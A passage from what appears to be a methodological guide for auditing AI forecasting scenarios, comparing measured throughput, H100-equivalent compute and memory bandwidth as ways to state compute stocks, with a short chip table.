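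Measured throughput comes closest to the quantity that matters in a scenario, because it includes the effects of memory, communication and software, but the figures go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* relays NVIDIA's report that software changes alone had doubled throughput on the same hardware. That round of tests did not include Google's Ironwood or Cerebras's chips. A stock measured in throughput would also grow whenever the software improved, even if no one made more chips. And nobody can yet measure the throughput of chips that a scenario places in 2028.

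Most scenarios are better described by both the compute stock in H100e, at dense 8-bit rates, and its total memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. Both come from datasheets, and the ratio of bandwidth to compute shows how well suited the chips are to generating text.

| Chip | H100e | Bandwidth, TB/s | TB/s per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B200 and B300 | 2.5 | 8 | 3.2 |
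| Dean's 2027 inference chip | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |

Claims about training should start from H100e and a stated utilisation. Claims about the number of AI workers should start from bandwidth and memory, and should come with the model's size, the context length and the speed of each copy. If the number of workers grows faster than bandwidth, the auditor should check whether the scenario assumes a smaller model, a shorter context or slower copies. Measured throughput is a better starting point for claims about a named model on existing chips, provided the scenario gives the date and the serving software.
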